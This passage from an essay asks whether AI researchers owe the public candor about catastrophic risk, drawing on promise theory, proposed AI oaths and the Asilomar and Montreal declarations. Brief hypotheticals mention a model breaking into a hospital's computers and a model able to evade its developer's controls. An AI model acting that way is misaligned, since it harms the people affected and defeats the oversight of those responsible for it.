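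The best reply is Atiyah's view that signers should answer for what their words would reasonably lead others to believe. Otherwise, anyone could escape a promise by claiming a private interpretation. This argument works well when the signed text mentions warning the public, but it helps little when the text is vague, because reasonable readers of "act responsibly" would not agree that it required disclosure.

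It is harder still to tell whether a text that states only an intention creates an obligation. Owens discusses a case from the legal scholar Charles Fried. A homeowner sells a house, keeps the empty lot next door, and tells the buyer he intends to build his own home there. Several years later he sells the lot to someone who builds a gas station. Owens thinks the seller need not have wronged the buyer, provided he was sincere and reasonable and made no promise. Scanlon would ask more of people in the seller's position. If they know the other person wants an assurance and do not intend to be bound, they should say at the time that they may change their minds. A researcher who signs "I intend to speak openly about risk" leaves the public in much the same position as the buyer.

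The main objection to the premise about reliance is that an oath has no promisee, since no particular person accepts it. The reply is that the argument requires only someone who is entitled to rely on the oath, and people who read an oath that the signer published to reassure them are good candidates. Voters are in a similar position, because they never individually accept a campaign promise but have good reason to complain when a politician breaks one.

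People can be entitled to rely on a promise even if they do not trust it. Liberman argues that promisers should not be released from their obligation because the promisee assumed they were unreliable. The same argument could be made against an opponent who says that the public no longer believes such oaths, so nobody really relies on them.

Confidentiality is a problem for the last premise. Researchers normally promise their employers secrecy before they sign any oath, and a theory from the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius implies that the earlier promise automatically takes precedence. Grotius compared promising to giving away property, and people cannot give away a freedom they no longer have, so a researcher who had already promised silence could not then promise to speak. But Grotius also said that nobody can bind themselves to do something "in itself unlawful". If hiding a mortal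 danger from the public is wrong in itself, the promise of secrecy never covered it.

Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, argues that two obligations can conflict without one cancelling the other. A parent who has promised to have lunch with a friend may discover that a child needs a lift home from school. Both obligations are real, and the parent has to breach one of them. Liberman, in work on campaign promises, likewise thinks that a promise can be wrong to make and still be a promise, as when someone agrees to drive the getaway car for a robbery. A researcher under a confidentiality agreement who swears to disclose everything has still taken an oath, even if it was wrong to do so.

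A stronger duty can override all or part of the duty of candor without showing that the duty never existed. A researcher who discovers that a model can design a dangerous virus has an excellent reason not to publish the design, but no reason to hide that the model is dangerous or how worried the researcher is. The duty of candor will therefore often still apply to a researcher's overall belief, even when a stronger duty overrides it for some of the evidence behind that belief.

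### What a public assertion commits the speaker to

A signer who has promised nothing can still have some duties. The AI researchers who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, for example, made an assertion, so Owens's duties of assertion apply to them.

The argument is that people who publicly assert that a risk is grave give others reason to believe it and act on it. They must therefore be sincere, have reasonable grounds, and say so if they change their minds. Unless they retract what they signed, they must not later imply that there is little to worry about, because listeners would end up with a false belief about either the risk or the speaker's opinion of it.

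Signers cannot opt out of these duties by saying that they only wanted politicians' attention, because they knew that a much wider audience would read a public statement. The signature also makes later reassurance more misleading. If a signer tells a reporter that the company "takes safety seriously" and says nothing more, a reporter who remembers the statement may well conclude that the signer has stopped worrying.

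But this argument does not require signers to volunteer information, and its duty to update applies only to those who become less worried. A researcher who signed in 2023 and now thinks the risk is negligible ought to say so. If a signer's estimate of the chance of extinction has risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 40 percent today, the signer has nothing to correct, because the statement only called reducing that risk a global priority, which the signer still believes. The public has more need to hear about this second kind of change.

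More precise assertions would partly fix this. A researcher who published an estimate of 5 percent would have to correct it if their estimate rose to 40 percent, but Evan Hubinger's figure of "more than 10 percent" would still be true and need no correction.

A guarantee commits the speaker to more than an ordinary assertion does, and Owens treats it as a special kind of promise. A seller who guarantees that a house will not subside has to shore it up or pay compensation if it starts to subside. Similarly, an executive who guaranteed that a model was safe would have a duty to act if it proved dangerous, whereas one who merely said it was safe would have to correct the statement.

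### Whether an oath adds anything to a general duty to warn

Someone who sees that a bridge has collapsed and that an approaching driver has not noticed must wave the car down, whether or not they have sworn an oath to do so. If everyone who knows of a grave danger already has a duty to warn the people it threatens, an oath to warn them looks redundant.

The duty to warn the driver is clear because the observer knows something the driver does not and can prevent a death with almost no sacrifice. Some AI cases are just as clear. A researcher who discovered that a model had broken into a hospital's computers, and that nobody had told the hospital, would have to make sure the hospital was told.

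It is less clear whether a researcher who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe within a decade has a duty to warn the public. The uncertainty alone does not remove the duty, since a one-in-ten chance that a bridge was down would still be reason to wave at an approaching driver. The risk of losing a job matters more, as does the fact that others have already warned the public. If forty people are waving at the driver, the forty-first might reasonably go home. Yet the public would learn a great deal if every researcher at a frontier AI company gave an estimate, even though each estimate adds little. A general duty that falls on each researcher separately is a poor way to get all of those estimates, and an oath they took together could work better.

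Older traditions disagreed about swearing to do what one already had to do. Leib reports one view in Jewish law that an oath to keep a biblical commandment had no force, because the whole people of Israel had already sworn at Sinai to keep the commandments. But a sixteenth-century code let people vow to keep a commandment to strengthen their resolve. Contract law has a similar problem with repeated promises. In a 1902 American case, a court held that people already bound to do a job at one price could not make a binding agreement to do it for more money.

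The sixteenth-century code seems right about AI researchers. A researcher may know that the public should hear about a danger and still find reasons to wait until after the next product launch. Having sworn to speak makes those reasons harder to accept. Colleagues and reporters also know what to ask about, and the researcher can less easily say that disclosure was somebody else's job. If the oath has a promisee, the promisee also gains a right to demand disclosure, which a general duty to warn may not give to anyone in particular.

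Researchers have a duty to warn whether or not they took the oath, but those who never took it may think they have no such duty. Owens observes that someone who already has an obligation does not escape it by saying "I can't promise to do it, though I shall try". For example, a passerby who knows a bridge is unsafe must wave down an approaching car even if he has declined to take an oath about bridges.

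An oath can also make the general duty to warn more specific. The promise "I will warn the public of grave dangers" mostly repeats that duty, without defining which dangers are grave or when to speak. The promise "Each January I will publish my estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, with my reasons" specifies an action and a date, so by February anyone could check whether the signer had kept it.

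## Oaths written for AI practitioners

Writers have proposed oaths for scientists since at least the 1950s and for AI practitioners since 2018. A few of the older oaths include a promise to warn the public, but most of the AI oaths do not, even when fear of catastrophe prompted them.

### From doctors to scientists

New physicians in ancient Greece swore the Hippocratic Oath to healing gods. It committed them to ethical standards and tied them to other physicians almost as family. The phrase people most associate with it, "first, do no harm", does not appear in the text. *Everything Is Not Terminator* (Weaver, 2020) reports that most medical schools no longer require the oath, and that those that do use a version written in 1964 by Louis Lasagna, academic dean of medicine at Tufts University. *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* (Müller, Chiodo and Franklin, 2021) reports that a third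 of US medical schools use Lasagna's text.

Two promises in Lasagna's oath concern disclosure. Doctors swear to respect their patients' privacy and not to be "ashamed to say 'I know not'". Neither promise requires them to warn the public.

In 1952 William Freeman proposed an oath for statisticians against misleading by selection, the second step of candor. They would swear not to be the kind of fraud "who selects figures to prove by chicanery a misnamed conclusion". The philosopher Karl Popper proposed a broader oath in a 1968 talk in Vienna. He noticed that the Hippocratic oath was an apprentice's oath, taken at the start of training, and rearranged its parts for students of science. They would accept a responsibility to help knowledge grow, and owe respect and loyalty to their teachers and fellow scientists. Loyalty to humanity came above both, and could support a duty to warn, but only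 by interpretation.

Two texts from the peace movement went further. In 1984 a few researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden published a code of ethics for scientists, reprinted in Fawcett's *The ethics of science and scholarship* (1994). It requires scientists to try to judge the possible consequences of their research and "make these judgments known". Such a judgment can be a forecast, so this wording would cover a researcher's private fear of an AI catastrophe, which the IEEE promise to disclose dangerous "factors" may not cover. But the quoted sentence doesn't specify whom to tell or by when. The second text is an oath reproduced by Science for Peace, a Canadian group. Its signers promise to "speak out against" research used for destructive purposes and to distinguish "between fact and conjecture" when they educate the public.

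The best-known call for a scientists' oath came from Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds and later campaigned against nuclear weapons. In *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) said that governments and companies sometimes conceal the purpose of research and mislead the public about it. He argued that scientists have a duty "to expose such malfeasance" and that whistle-blowing should become part of their ethos, even though the personal consequences may be severe. He also proposed "a voluntary Hippocratic Oath", which he thought would be especially valuable for young scientists.

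Rotblat later endorsed a pledge from the US student branch of Pugwash, the movement against nuclear weapons, that left out whistle-blowing. Signers promise to work for a better world, not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment", and to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act. A chemist who learned that an employer was lying about a toxic leak could keep all of these promises without telling anyone.

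The omission is odd, because the movement's leaders believed in a duty to warn. According to Physics World's *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath* (1997), the mathematician Michael Atiyah, then president of the Pugwash Conferences, argued at a 1997 meeting in London that scientists must inform others of dangers because they have the skill to interpret the data. Two years later, in *Science and Humanity at the Turn of the Millennium*, Rotblat (1999) argued that the oath would at least have "an important symbolic value" and might get young scientists thinking.

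The clearest promise of candor in this tradition comes from finance. After the 2008 crash, Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott wrote an oath for financial modelers, which Müller and colleagues quote. The modeler promises not to give users "false comfort about its accuracy" and to "make explicit its assumptions and oversights". The oath covers only the model and its users, but it specifies what information the modeler must volunteer and to whom.

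### The AI oaths from 2018 to 2025

In January 2018 Microsoft published a book on AI and society in which two of its executives, Brad Smith and Harry Shum, argued that "it could make sense" to bind coders to a pledge like the one doctors take (Simonite, *Should Data Scientists Adhere to a Hippocratic Oath?*, 2018). That March, Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, wrote such an oath in TechCrunch (*A hippocratic oath for artificial intelligence practitioners*, 2018). He wanted universities to require students to recite it before they graduated (VentureBeat, *For the sake of us all, AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath*, 2018).

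Etzioni edited Lasagna's text but kept much of its wording. He replaced the warning against overtreatment and "therapeutic nihilism" with one against over-optimism and uninformed pessimism. He added "nor let my technology do so" to "I must not play at God", and wrote new lines on bias, inequality and AI that works with people instead of replacing them. He dropped the promise to say "I know not", which is a pity, since people who build systems they only partly understand need it more than most doctors do.

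Etzioni's draft oath does not require practitioners to disclose dangers, catastrophic or otherwise. They swear to "tread with care in matters of life and death" and accept "special obligations to all my fellow human beings". A reader could stretch those obligations to include a duty to warn, but doctors who take Lasagna's oath accept the same ones, and nobody reads them as a duty to make public forecasts.

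Two lines in Etzioni's oath are promises about software: "My AI will prevent harm whenever it can" and "My AI will seek to collaborate with people". Read literally, they are guarantees, so even a careful developer would break the oath if their system hurt somebody. They could also be read more loosely, as expressing a hope. Neither reading requires the developer to tell the public when things go wrong.

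Weaver, a lawyer, reprints Etzioni's draft alongside several others. The Academy.ai, a school in Barcelona, required its AI students to sign an ethical contract that included a promise to "disobey unjust requests". Weaver thought the contract unrealistically altruistic and proposed ten promises instead. Developers would promise to understand how their work functions "in all ways" and to be able to explain how it produces any particular output. No developer of a large language model could keep that promise today, and it would not require developers to share their explanations with anyone. By contrast, the 2004 oath that Phillip Laplante wrote for software engineers, which Weaver also reprints, would have them swear "to hold in confidence all information that comes to my knowledge" in their work.

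In 2019 the mathematician Hannah Fry called for a Hippocratic oath for mathematicians, mainly on educational grounds. She said that medical students learn ethics from day one, but in mathematics it is "a bolt-on at best".

Siafakas, a lung specialist, introduced catastrophic risk to the discussion in *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, published in AAAI's magazine in 2021. The paper starts from the fear that a superintelligent machine could be humanity's last invention. Siafakas suggests that scientists' earlier oaths may have failed because they came after the nuclear bomb, when nobody could stop the arms race. AI scientists still had time to take an oath before a superintelligent machine existed.

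The text that follows contains surprisingly little about that machine. Scientists would swear to share knowledge with colleagues to make AI safe, to weigh the consequences for humankind before acting, to declare conflicts of interest, and never to use AI to develop lethal weapons. They would also swear to take all necessary steps to prevent professional misconduct "even if my life is in danger". Siafakas expected the oath to make the public and politicians much more aware of the threat, but no clause requires scientists to tell them that the next system might kill everyone.

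*The Oath of Researchers and Developers* (Gams, 2025), by a computer scientist at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, is the AI-era text that comes closest to a duty of candor. In the fourth of its seven clauses, researchers promise to share knowledge with "the broader public" and to protect confidentiality "only when it serves the greater good". Gams explains that researchers who stay silent about known scientific facts neglect their professional responsibilities. In his example, an economist who finds that selling a national bank would harm the country must actively promote the finding, and not doing so is "close to neglecting the Oath". By the same reasoning, a researcher whose tests showed that a model could evade its developer's controls would have to publicize the result.

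Gams is less clear about what he would require of a researcher who has a worry but no result to support it. He separates personal opinion, which anyone may hold, from claims within a researcher's own field, which must survive professional scrutiny. An estimate that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone fits neither category well, because it concerns the researcher's field but no accepted method can test it. Gams discusses the "slight chance of the program going astray" under a different clause, where he asks for precautions, not disclosure. He also lists intellectual property among the grounds for withholding details, which would benefit AI companies.

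### Suskind's Hinton Oath

Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, wrote an oath for AI engineers after watching her son recite the doctors' oath at a white coat ceremony. Her oath, set out in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025), contains nine promises and is named after Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who has warned that AI systems could escape human control.

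Four of them express general values and do not require engineers to say anything. Engineers would use their skills to improve human life, favor human agency when they are uncertain about harm, treat the people behind each dataset with dignity, and build systems that strengthen human judgment.

The promise about training data would require engineers to volunteer facts. They would "clearly attribute the sources" of that data and be transparent about what data their systems use, though Suskind does not specify to whom or when. This would help an author whose books a company had used without permission, but the public would learn very little about whether the resulting model was dangerous.

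Engineers would also promise not to create tools "that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed". As written, this is the strictest rule about catastrophe in any of the AI oaths, because an engineer who thought a planned system uncontrollable would have to stop working on it. They would not have to tell anyone why, however. The clause is also hard to apply to an engineer who sees a 10 percent chance that control will fail.

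A further promise rules out systems designed to "deceive, manipulate, or misrepresent reality". It covers what engineers build, so an engineer who gave a reporter false reassurance would not break it. Another commits engineers to putting "collaboration, transparency, and the long-term health of people and planet" above short-term gain, without specifying what they should be transparent about. Before deployment, engineers must also ask "Who benefits and who bears the risks?", but they need not publish the answer or tell the people who bear the risks.

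Suskind quotes Lasagna's "I know not" among the vows that medical students take but, like Etzioni, offers no equivalent for AI. She presents the text as a starting point for people who know the field better than she does.

### The Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners

The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI) has the most developed project. According to OCTAI's *Methodology*, it began after engineers in the industry approached a group of Christian academics for guidance. An invitation-only workshop on September 22 and 23, 2025, was meant to produce a first version of the oath, and OCTAI's *Looking Ahead* (2025) called the event "a beginning, not a conclusion". In 2026 the group opened a companion letter for signature and published a draft of the oath for public comment.

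In OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, practitioners make their commitments before witnesses, either in the presence of God or "in the light of truth and my conscience". They first promise to be optimistic, cautious and humble, and to respect human dignity. Their next promises, about purpose, are to make their work "governable", align it with worthy motivations and develop it for the common good. Their promises about responsibility are to be honest about their work, build with restraint, and respect human identity, creativity and employment. Finally, they promise to uphold the oath's integrity.

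The honesty promise is to "demonstrate honesty in how I describe my work". This reaches at least the second step of candor, because a researcher who describes a project in glowing terms while privately expecting it to end in disaster has not described it honestly. It probably also reaches the third if somebody asks the researcher how dangerous the project is. But the promise applies only when the researcher describes the work, so it does not constrain a researcher who never discusses it in public.

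The promise to make one's work governable is a better basis for a duty to volunteer information, because regulators and voters cannot govern a technology whose dangers its makers keep to themselves. But an engineer acting in good faith would more naturally take "governable" to mean that a system has an off switch and keeps good logs.

The open letter, which also serves as the oath's preamble, comes closer to the subject. When conscience conflicts with the demands of their profession, signers "will exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience". The next sentence acknowledges "wide variation in individual agency to effect change or speak out". This is fair to a junior engineer whose visa depends on the job, but it gives the head of a laboratory the same latitude. OCTAI could have added that people with more power to speak have a stronger duty to do so.

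The five questions that distinguish the legal duties of lawyers, hospitals and officials get much thinner answers here.

| | Suskind's Hinton Oath | OCTAI's Oxford Oath | Gams's oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | AI engineers who recite it | AI practitioners who profess it before witnesses | Researchers and developers who take it |
| What must they say? | Where their training data comes from and what data their systems use | Nothing unprompted, but descriptions of their work must be honest | Their findings, and established facts the public needs |
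| To whom? | Not stated | Whoever hears the description | Other scientists and the public |
| When? | Not stated | Whenever they describe their work | No deadline, but only severe circumstances justify delay |
| What follows if they don't? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Other researchers shun them, in extreme cases from all positions |

### How many people have sworn

Very few people have put their names to these texts. OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI* lists 97 confirmed signatories, but signing the letter does not amount to taking the oath. Lyndon Drake, an Oxford chaplain and researcher who works on the project, said in June 2026 that OCTAI would spend some months on the text before forming a fellowship of people who had professed it. His reason, given in *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (Drake, 2026), was that an oath should last a very long time. Etzioni, Siafakas, Gams and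 Suskind published texts for others to adopt, but no public register records anyone who has sworn them.

Older pledges drew different numbers of signers. According to Times Higher Education, Rotblat said that thousands of young scientists had signed the student pledge. An "Oath of Prometheus" for operations researchers, who apply mathematics to decisions in business and government, had only 75 signers by 2009, seven years after its publication. The student pledge had an organization behind it and supporters who wanted it in degree ceremonies, where people sign as a group. If that explains the difference, an AI oath will need universities or employers to adopt it, because few people will sign one that is only published in an article or on a website.

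### The case for an oath

Drake's argument concerns most people who work in AI, who do not run companies or governments but still make moral decisions in their daily work. An engineer, for example, may have to decide whether to include an odd test result in a report. No regulator will see that decision, but an oath the engineer has sworn might still affect it. Drake hopes that many such people could build an ethos "bottom up", which would in time influence how the rest of society thinks about AI.

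An oath might also help employees stand up to their employers. Siafakas lists protection from malicious employers among its benefits. The biologist John Sulston similarly proposed in 2001 that scientists declare their intention to be wholly truthful in public, partly to protect them from employers who would prefer them not to be. An engineer who has sworn an oath can cite it when refusing a dishonest request, which is easier than accusing a manager of dishonesty. But an oath, like a professional code, gives little protection while managers can give the work to someone who isn't bound by it, and few AI practitioners have signed one.

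Supporters disagree about whether there should be a single oath, though a shared ethos presumably needs a shared text. Siafakas told D'Agostino that one universal oath would be much better than many, while the investor Spiros Margaris wanted as many versions as people cared to write. Around the turn of the century, the ethicist Vivian Weil had already collected 101 existing or proposed codes from groups of scientists and engineers. Multiple oaths are now being written for AI, and nobody has yet persuaded the field to settle on one.

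### The case against

Medicine may be the wrong model for an AI oath because AI researchers, unlike doctors, usually don't know whom their work will affect. Müller and colleagues point out that doctors who take Lasagna's oath swear a "covenant" with their peers and an accrediting body, and that neither party exists in the same form for mathematicians. Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told D'Agostino that the analogy with medicine was "too impoverished" to guide AI research. Not knowing who might be harmed, or how, is a serious problem for a promise to do no harm, but it matters much less for a promise to be candid, which only requires an audience.

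Research also has uses that nobody can foresee. The biologist Lewis Wolpert attacked Rotblat's pledge on this ground in 2002. In the 1960s biologists moved the nuclei of adult frog cells into emptied eggs to find out whether cells lose genes as an embryo develops. Some of the eggs grew into cloned frogs, but cloning was incidental to the experiment. Even if those biologists had sworn to consider the implications of their work, they could hardly have considered cloning. Wolpert also objected to scientists making ethical decisions on the public's behalf, which he considered a job for elected representatives.

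Yet Wolpert believed that scientists have one responsibility beyond those of other citizens, which is "to put their work and its possible applications in the public domain". The leading critic of the pledge therefore asked for more disclosure than the pledge does. His reasoning suits catastrophic risk well. If elected representatives are to decide what to do about AI, they need to know what the people building it expect to happen. The foresight problem is also smaller here, because many AI researchers already have a view about catastrophe. (Publishing the work itself is another matter when it could help somebody build a weapon.)

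Most of these oaths are easy to swear because their wording is vague. Any practitioner would promise to have "worthy motivations", and colleagues could not show that one lacked them. John Nosta, a member of a Google health advisory board, told D'Agostino that an oath seemed "more of a 'feel good' tactic than a practical solution". Participants at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2000 worried that an oath would make scientists look good without changing what they did. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil supports an oath for her field but thinks it is not enough, because "data scientists are not corporations" and the corporations make the important decisions.

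Participants at the 2000 meeting were more concerned that opponents of a line of work, such as stem cell research, could use an oath to shut it down. Irving Lerch, writing for the American Physical Society, worried about giving power over science to "an authoritarian meritocracy". The sixth clause of Gams's oath shows how this could happen. People who took the oath would have to support only researchers who follow it and insist on "detaching" the rest from scientific ranks. His examples of what following it means include particular positions on sex and gender, and he questions whether an editor who mocked voters can stand for objective science. An oath like this would make its author's opinions, right or wrong, a condition of employment.

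This objection mostly doesn't apply to a promise of candor, because such a promise forbids no research. Alarming estimates might still lead politicians to restrict the field, but that would be the public's representatives responding to what researchers believe, not a professional clique deciding who may work.

To address the lack of enforcement, Weaver suggests that companies put the oath in their employee handbooks, whose terms typically become conditions of employment. This would make candor harder, because employees would owe the oath to their employer. The company would decide when to enforce it and could excuse staff from any promise to warn the public about its products.

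### A clause that would create a duty of candor

OCTAI invites anyone to propose changes to its draft, according to OCTAI's *Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners*. Somebody who wanted the oath to include a duty of candor about catastrophic risk might propose this:

> While I train, test or manage frontier AI models, and for two years afterwards, I will publish each January my honest estimate of the chance that AI will kill at least a billion people within ten years, with my main reasons and the best evidence against them. If my odds double or halve, I will publish a new estimate within a week. I will never give anyone false comfort about this risk. If I must withhold a reason, I will say so and give it to the body named below. That body may excuse me from part of this promise and may announce that I have broken it.

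Every phrase settles something that the published oaths leave open, and most could reasonably have gone the other way.

The author has to decide whom to bind. "Train, test or manage" includes executives and excludes payroll staff, but it also excludes academics who may know as much as anyone. The two extra years cover people who resign. Without them, a company could lose its most worried researchers and the public would never hear why. Junior staff are a harder case. Following the Oxford letter, the author could let them send their estimates to the named body, which would publish the spread of answers without names. The public would learn nearly as much, but nobody could compare a particular researcher's estimate with what they told a reporter.

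Everyone has to estimate the same thing. If one researcher estimates the chance of human extinction by 2036 and another the chance of a billion deaths this century, nobody can compare the answers. A billion deaths and ten years are both arbitrary thresholds, but any fixed choice is better than none. Some honest researchers will say that they have no number. The author could let them give a range or explain why they cannot give one, but everyone who would rather not answer might then do the same.

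If the rule for updates required researchers to report only changes of at least ten percentage points, a rise from 1 to 5 percent would go unreported. If it required a report only when the probability at least doubled, a rise from 60 to 95 percent would go unreported. Both changes are large when measured in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds rise about fivefold in the first case, from 1:99 to 1:19, and almost thirteenfold in the second, from 1.5:1 to 19:1.

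"False comfort" comes from Derman and Wilmott's oath for financial modelers. A researcher who publishes an alarming number and later reassures reporters about it would break this clause. The phrase is the vaguest in the clause, and the author may want to add an example.

The named body acts as the promisee and can demand the estimate or grant an exception. An employer would be a bad choice for the reasons that apply to Weaver's handbook. A regulator would be better, but the author would have to find one willing to receive secrets from people who may be breaking their contracts by sending them.

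Whoever writes the oath must also decide when the clause starts to bind. The first researcher at a company to publish a risk estimate of 20 percent would look like an alarmist or a traitor, and colleagues who put the risk at 1 percent would have little reason to publish theirs. The clause could take effect only once two-thirds of a company's eligible staff had sworn it. Nobody would then have to be the first to publish, and the published estimates would include those of people who are not especially worried. But a company could prevent the clause from taking effect by persuading just over a third of its eligible staff not to swear.

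## The Asilomar AI Principles and the Montreal Declaration

Thousands of people have signed declarations of AI principles, while few have sworn an AI oath. Two of the most prominent declarations are the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 and the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence of 2018. The Asilomar principles mention catastrophic risk but do not require anyone to disclose information about it. The Montreal Declaration has a clause on reporting errors and unexpected effects that comes much closer to a duty of candor, although its principles never mention catastrophe.

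### How a conference chose the Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute held the conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had earlier drawn up principles on recombinant DNA. The institute describes its conferences of this kind as "invite-only". Attendees were leaders from universities and industry.

*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were written. The organizers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, collected the views they found on how to manage the technology, and condensed the overlapping ones into draft principles. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, added new ones, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The organizers then surveyed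 all the participants on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 percent supported.

The 90 percent threshold applied to each principle separately, so it does not mean that this share of participants supported the whole list. If a different tenth of the participants had rejected each of ten principles, nobody would have supported all 23. In practice, the same few people probably objected to several principles, and most participants may have liked the entire list. But a signature on the list is weak evidence of what the signer thinks about any one principle.

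Two signers of the Asilomar AI Principles interpreted principle 19, "Capability Caution", differently. Under that principle, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but added that "this principle bothers me", because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He worried much more about job losses and about terrorists programming AI to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become "maximally capable" and to prepare for that. The Future of Life Institute deserves credit for publishing these comments, because the list of signatures alone would not have shown that the two disagreed.

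Requiring 90 percent approval also favors principles that require little of the participants. A group with many industry leaders in it would be unlikely to give that much support to a duty to publish their private estimates of the chance of disaster.

### How Montreal consulted the public

The organizers of the Montreal Declaration wanted ordinary citizens to help write it. The Université de Montréal began with a forum on November 2 and 3, 2017, and presented a preliminary declaration at the end of it. A committee of nine academics and researchers had built this draft around seven values: autonomy, justice, well-being, privacy, democracy, knowledge and responsibility. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher, and Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design, directed the project. They write in *Démarche et méthodologie* (2018) that the committee deliberately kept the draft simple and uncontroversial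 to leave the public room to interpret and add to it.

Between February and October 2018, the organizers held about 15 workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and other interested people. Some came to "citizen cafés" and others to full-day sessions. They discussed imagined situations set in 2025, such as how self-driving cars should share the street, and then proposed ways to deal with the problems they found. Other people answered an online questionnaire or sent in written submissions.

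The consultation changed the text a good deal. The final version has ten principles. One of the new ones is prudence, which the organizers added because participants repeatedly questioned whether they could trust AI systems. The organizers also split justice into equity and inclusion. Participants had asked for a principle that people should be able to understand algorithmic decisions, and the organizers put this under democratic participation. Most of the Montreal clauses on disclosure are in prudence and democratic participation, so the public deserves some credit for them.

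The Montreal Declaration had no equivalent of Asilomar's 90 percent rule. Dilhac and Abrassart say that there is no ready-made formula for choosing principles and that the final ones were chosen through deliberation, so nobody can say how many participants supported a particular clause. Experts also wrote the declaration. The Université de Montréal credits a team of 18 on its website, including Joëlle Pineau, who directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal at the time, and Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who had attended the Asilomar conference and signed its principles.

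According to Dilhac and Abrassart, some members of the public asked whether the exercise was a rather futile academic project, whether the world already had too many manifestos on AI ethics, and whether writing principles for AI amounted to endorsing it. The two directors thought these were fair questions, but answered that deploring the technology alone would not stop it or change its direction.

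### Who signed

The Future of Life Institute's page for the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) shows 5,720 signatures. In its analysis *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted almost 1,800 AI researchers and almost 4,000 other signers, which suggests that researchers account for a little under a third of the signatures.

Some of the signers have had great influence over AI. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google, Elon Musk, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, along with the physicist Stephen Hawking and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. It also lists research leaders at OpenAI, Facebook and Apple.

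The Université de Montréal launched the final Montreal Declaration on December 4, 2018, in front of about 500 people, according to Robohub's *The Montreal Declaration*. More than 2,200 individuals have signed it, according to *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* from CIDOB, a research center in Barcelona. The Université de Montréal's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* lists 306 organizations, although Prologue AI appears twice under slightly different spellings. The signatories include the University of Waterloo, the Quebec Liberal Party, and the professional orders of Quebec's land surveyors and medical technologists.

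Many of these organizations do not build AI. Bretel (2023), in *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, contacted nearly 150 of them and held about ten interviews. The participants included investment funds, software companies, artists and centers that help people in difficulty. Many signers had only a distant connection with computing and had read the declaration as a general charter of ethics. An artist can sincerely support a rule that developers should report errors, but the rule will probably never apply to the artist's own work.

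The professional orders that signed the declaration license and discipline their members in Quebec, but nobody has that power over AI researchers. The land surveyors' order could, in principle, write part of the declaration into its own professional code, but that would bind only land surveyors.

### Candor in the Asilomar principles

Several Asilomar principles concern openness, but none of them requires a researcher to tell the public about a danger.

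Principle 4, on research culture, comes closest in its wording. It calls for "cooperation, trust, and transparency", but only "among researchers and developers of AI". Two competing laboratories could satisfy it by sharing all their concerns only with each other.

Principle 3 calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policymakers. A signer who believed the technology might kill everyone but left that out when briefing a legislator would fall short of this norm, since an exchange in which researchers hid their main fear would hardly be healthy. But a researcher who never talks to legislators has not clearly violated it, because the principle describes a relationship between two groups and does not specify what either must tell the other.

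Principle 7, "Failure Transparency", says that people should be able to find out why a system did harm. This is a requirement about how engineers build systems, for example by keeping records of what a system did. A company could keep such records, find out why its model had caused an accident, and never disclose the answer. The principle also applies only after harm has occurred, which is too late for a risk of extinction.

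Principle 21 requires people to plan for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and to work to reduce them in proportion to "their expected impact". Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number.

The phrase "expected impact" gives principle 21 more content than it might seem to have. The expected impact of a risk is normally its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. There are about 8 billion people alive. A signer who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent therefore expects, on average, 800 million deaths, while one who puts it at 0.001 percent expects 80,000. If effort should be proportional to expected impact, the more worried signer should support ten thousand times as much effort. (Counting the future generations who would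 never be born would raise both figures, but would leave the ratio unchanged.)

Outsiders cannot tell whether the head of an AI company is living up to principle 21 unless they know how large that person believes the risk is. A safety budget that looks generous if the risk is 0.001 percent would be far too small if it is 10 percent. This is a good reason for people who endorse the principle to publish their estimates, but signing it did not commit them to do so. A signer could comply by estimating the risk privately and spending accordingly.

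Like anyone who makes a public assertion, signers of principle 21 cannot honestly dismiss catastrophic or existential AI risks as science fiction later without admitting that they have changed their minds.

### Montreal's reporting clause

The main clause on disclosure in the Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is the fourth under democratic participation. Under this clause, the discovery of errors, data leaks, security breaches and "unexpected or undesirable effects" must "imperatively be reported" to the relevant public authorities, stakeholders and the people affected.

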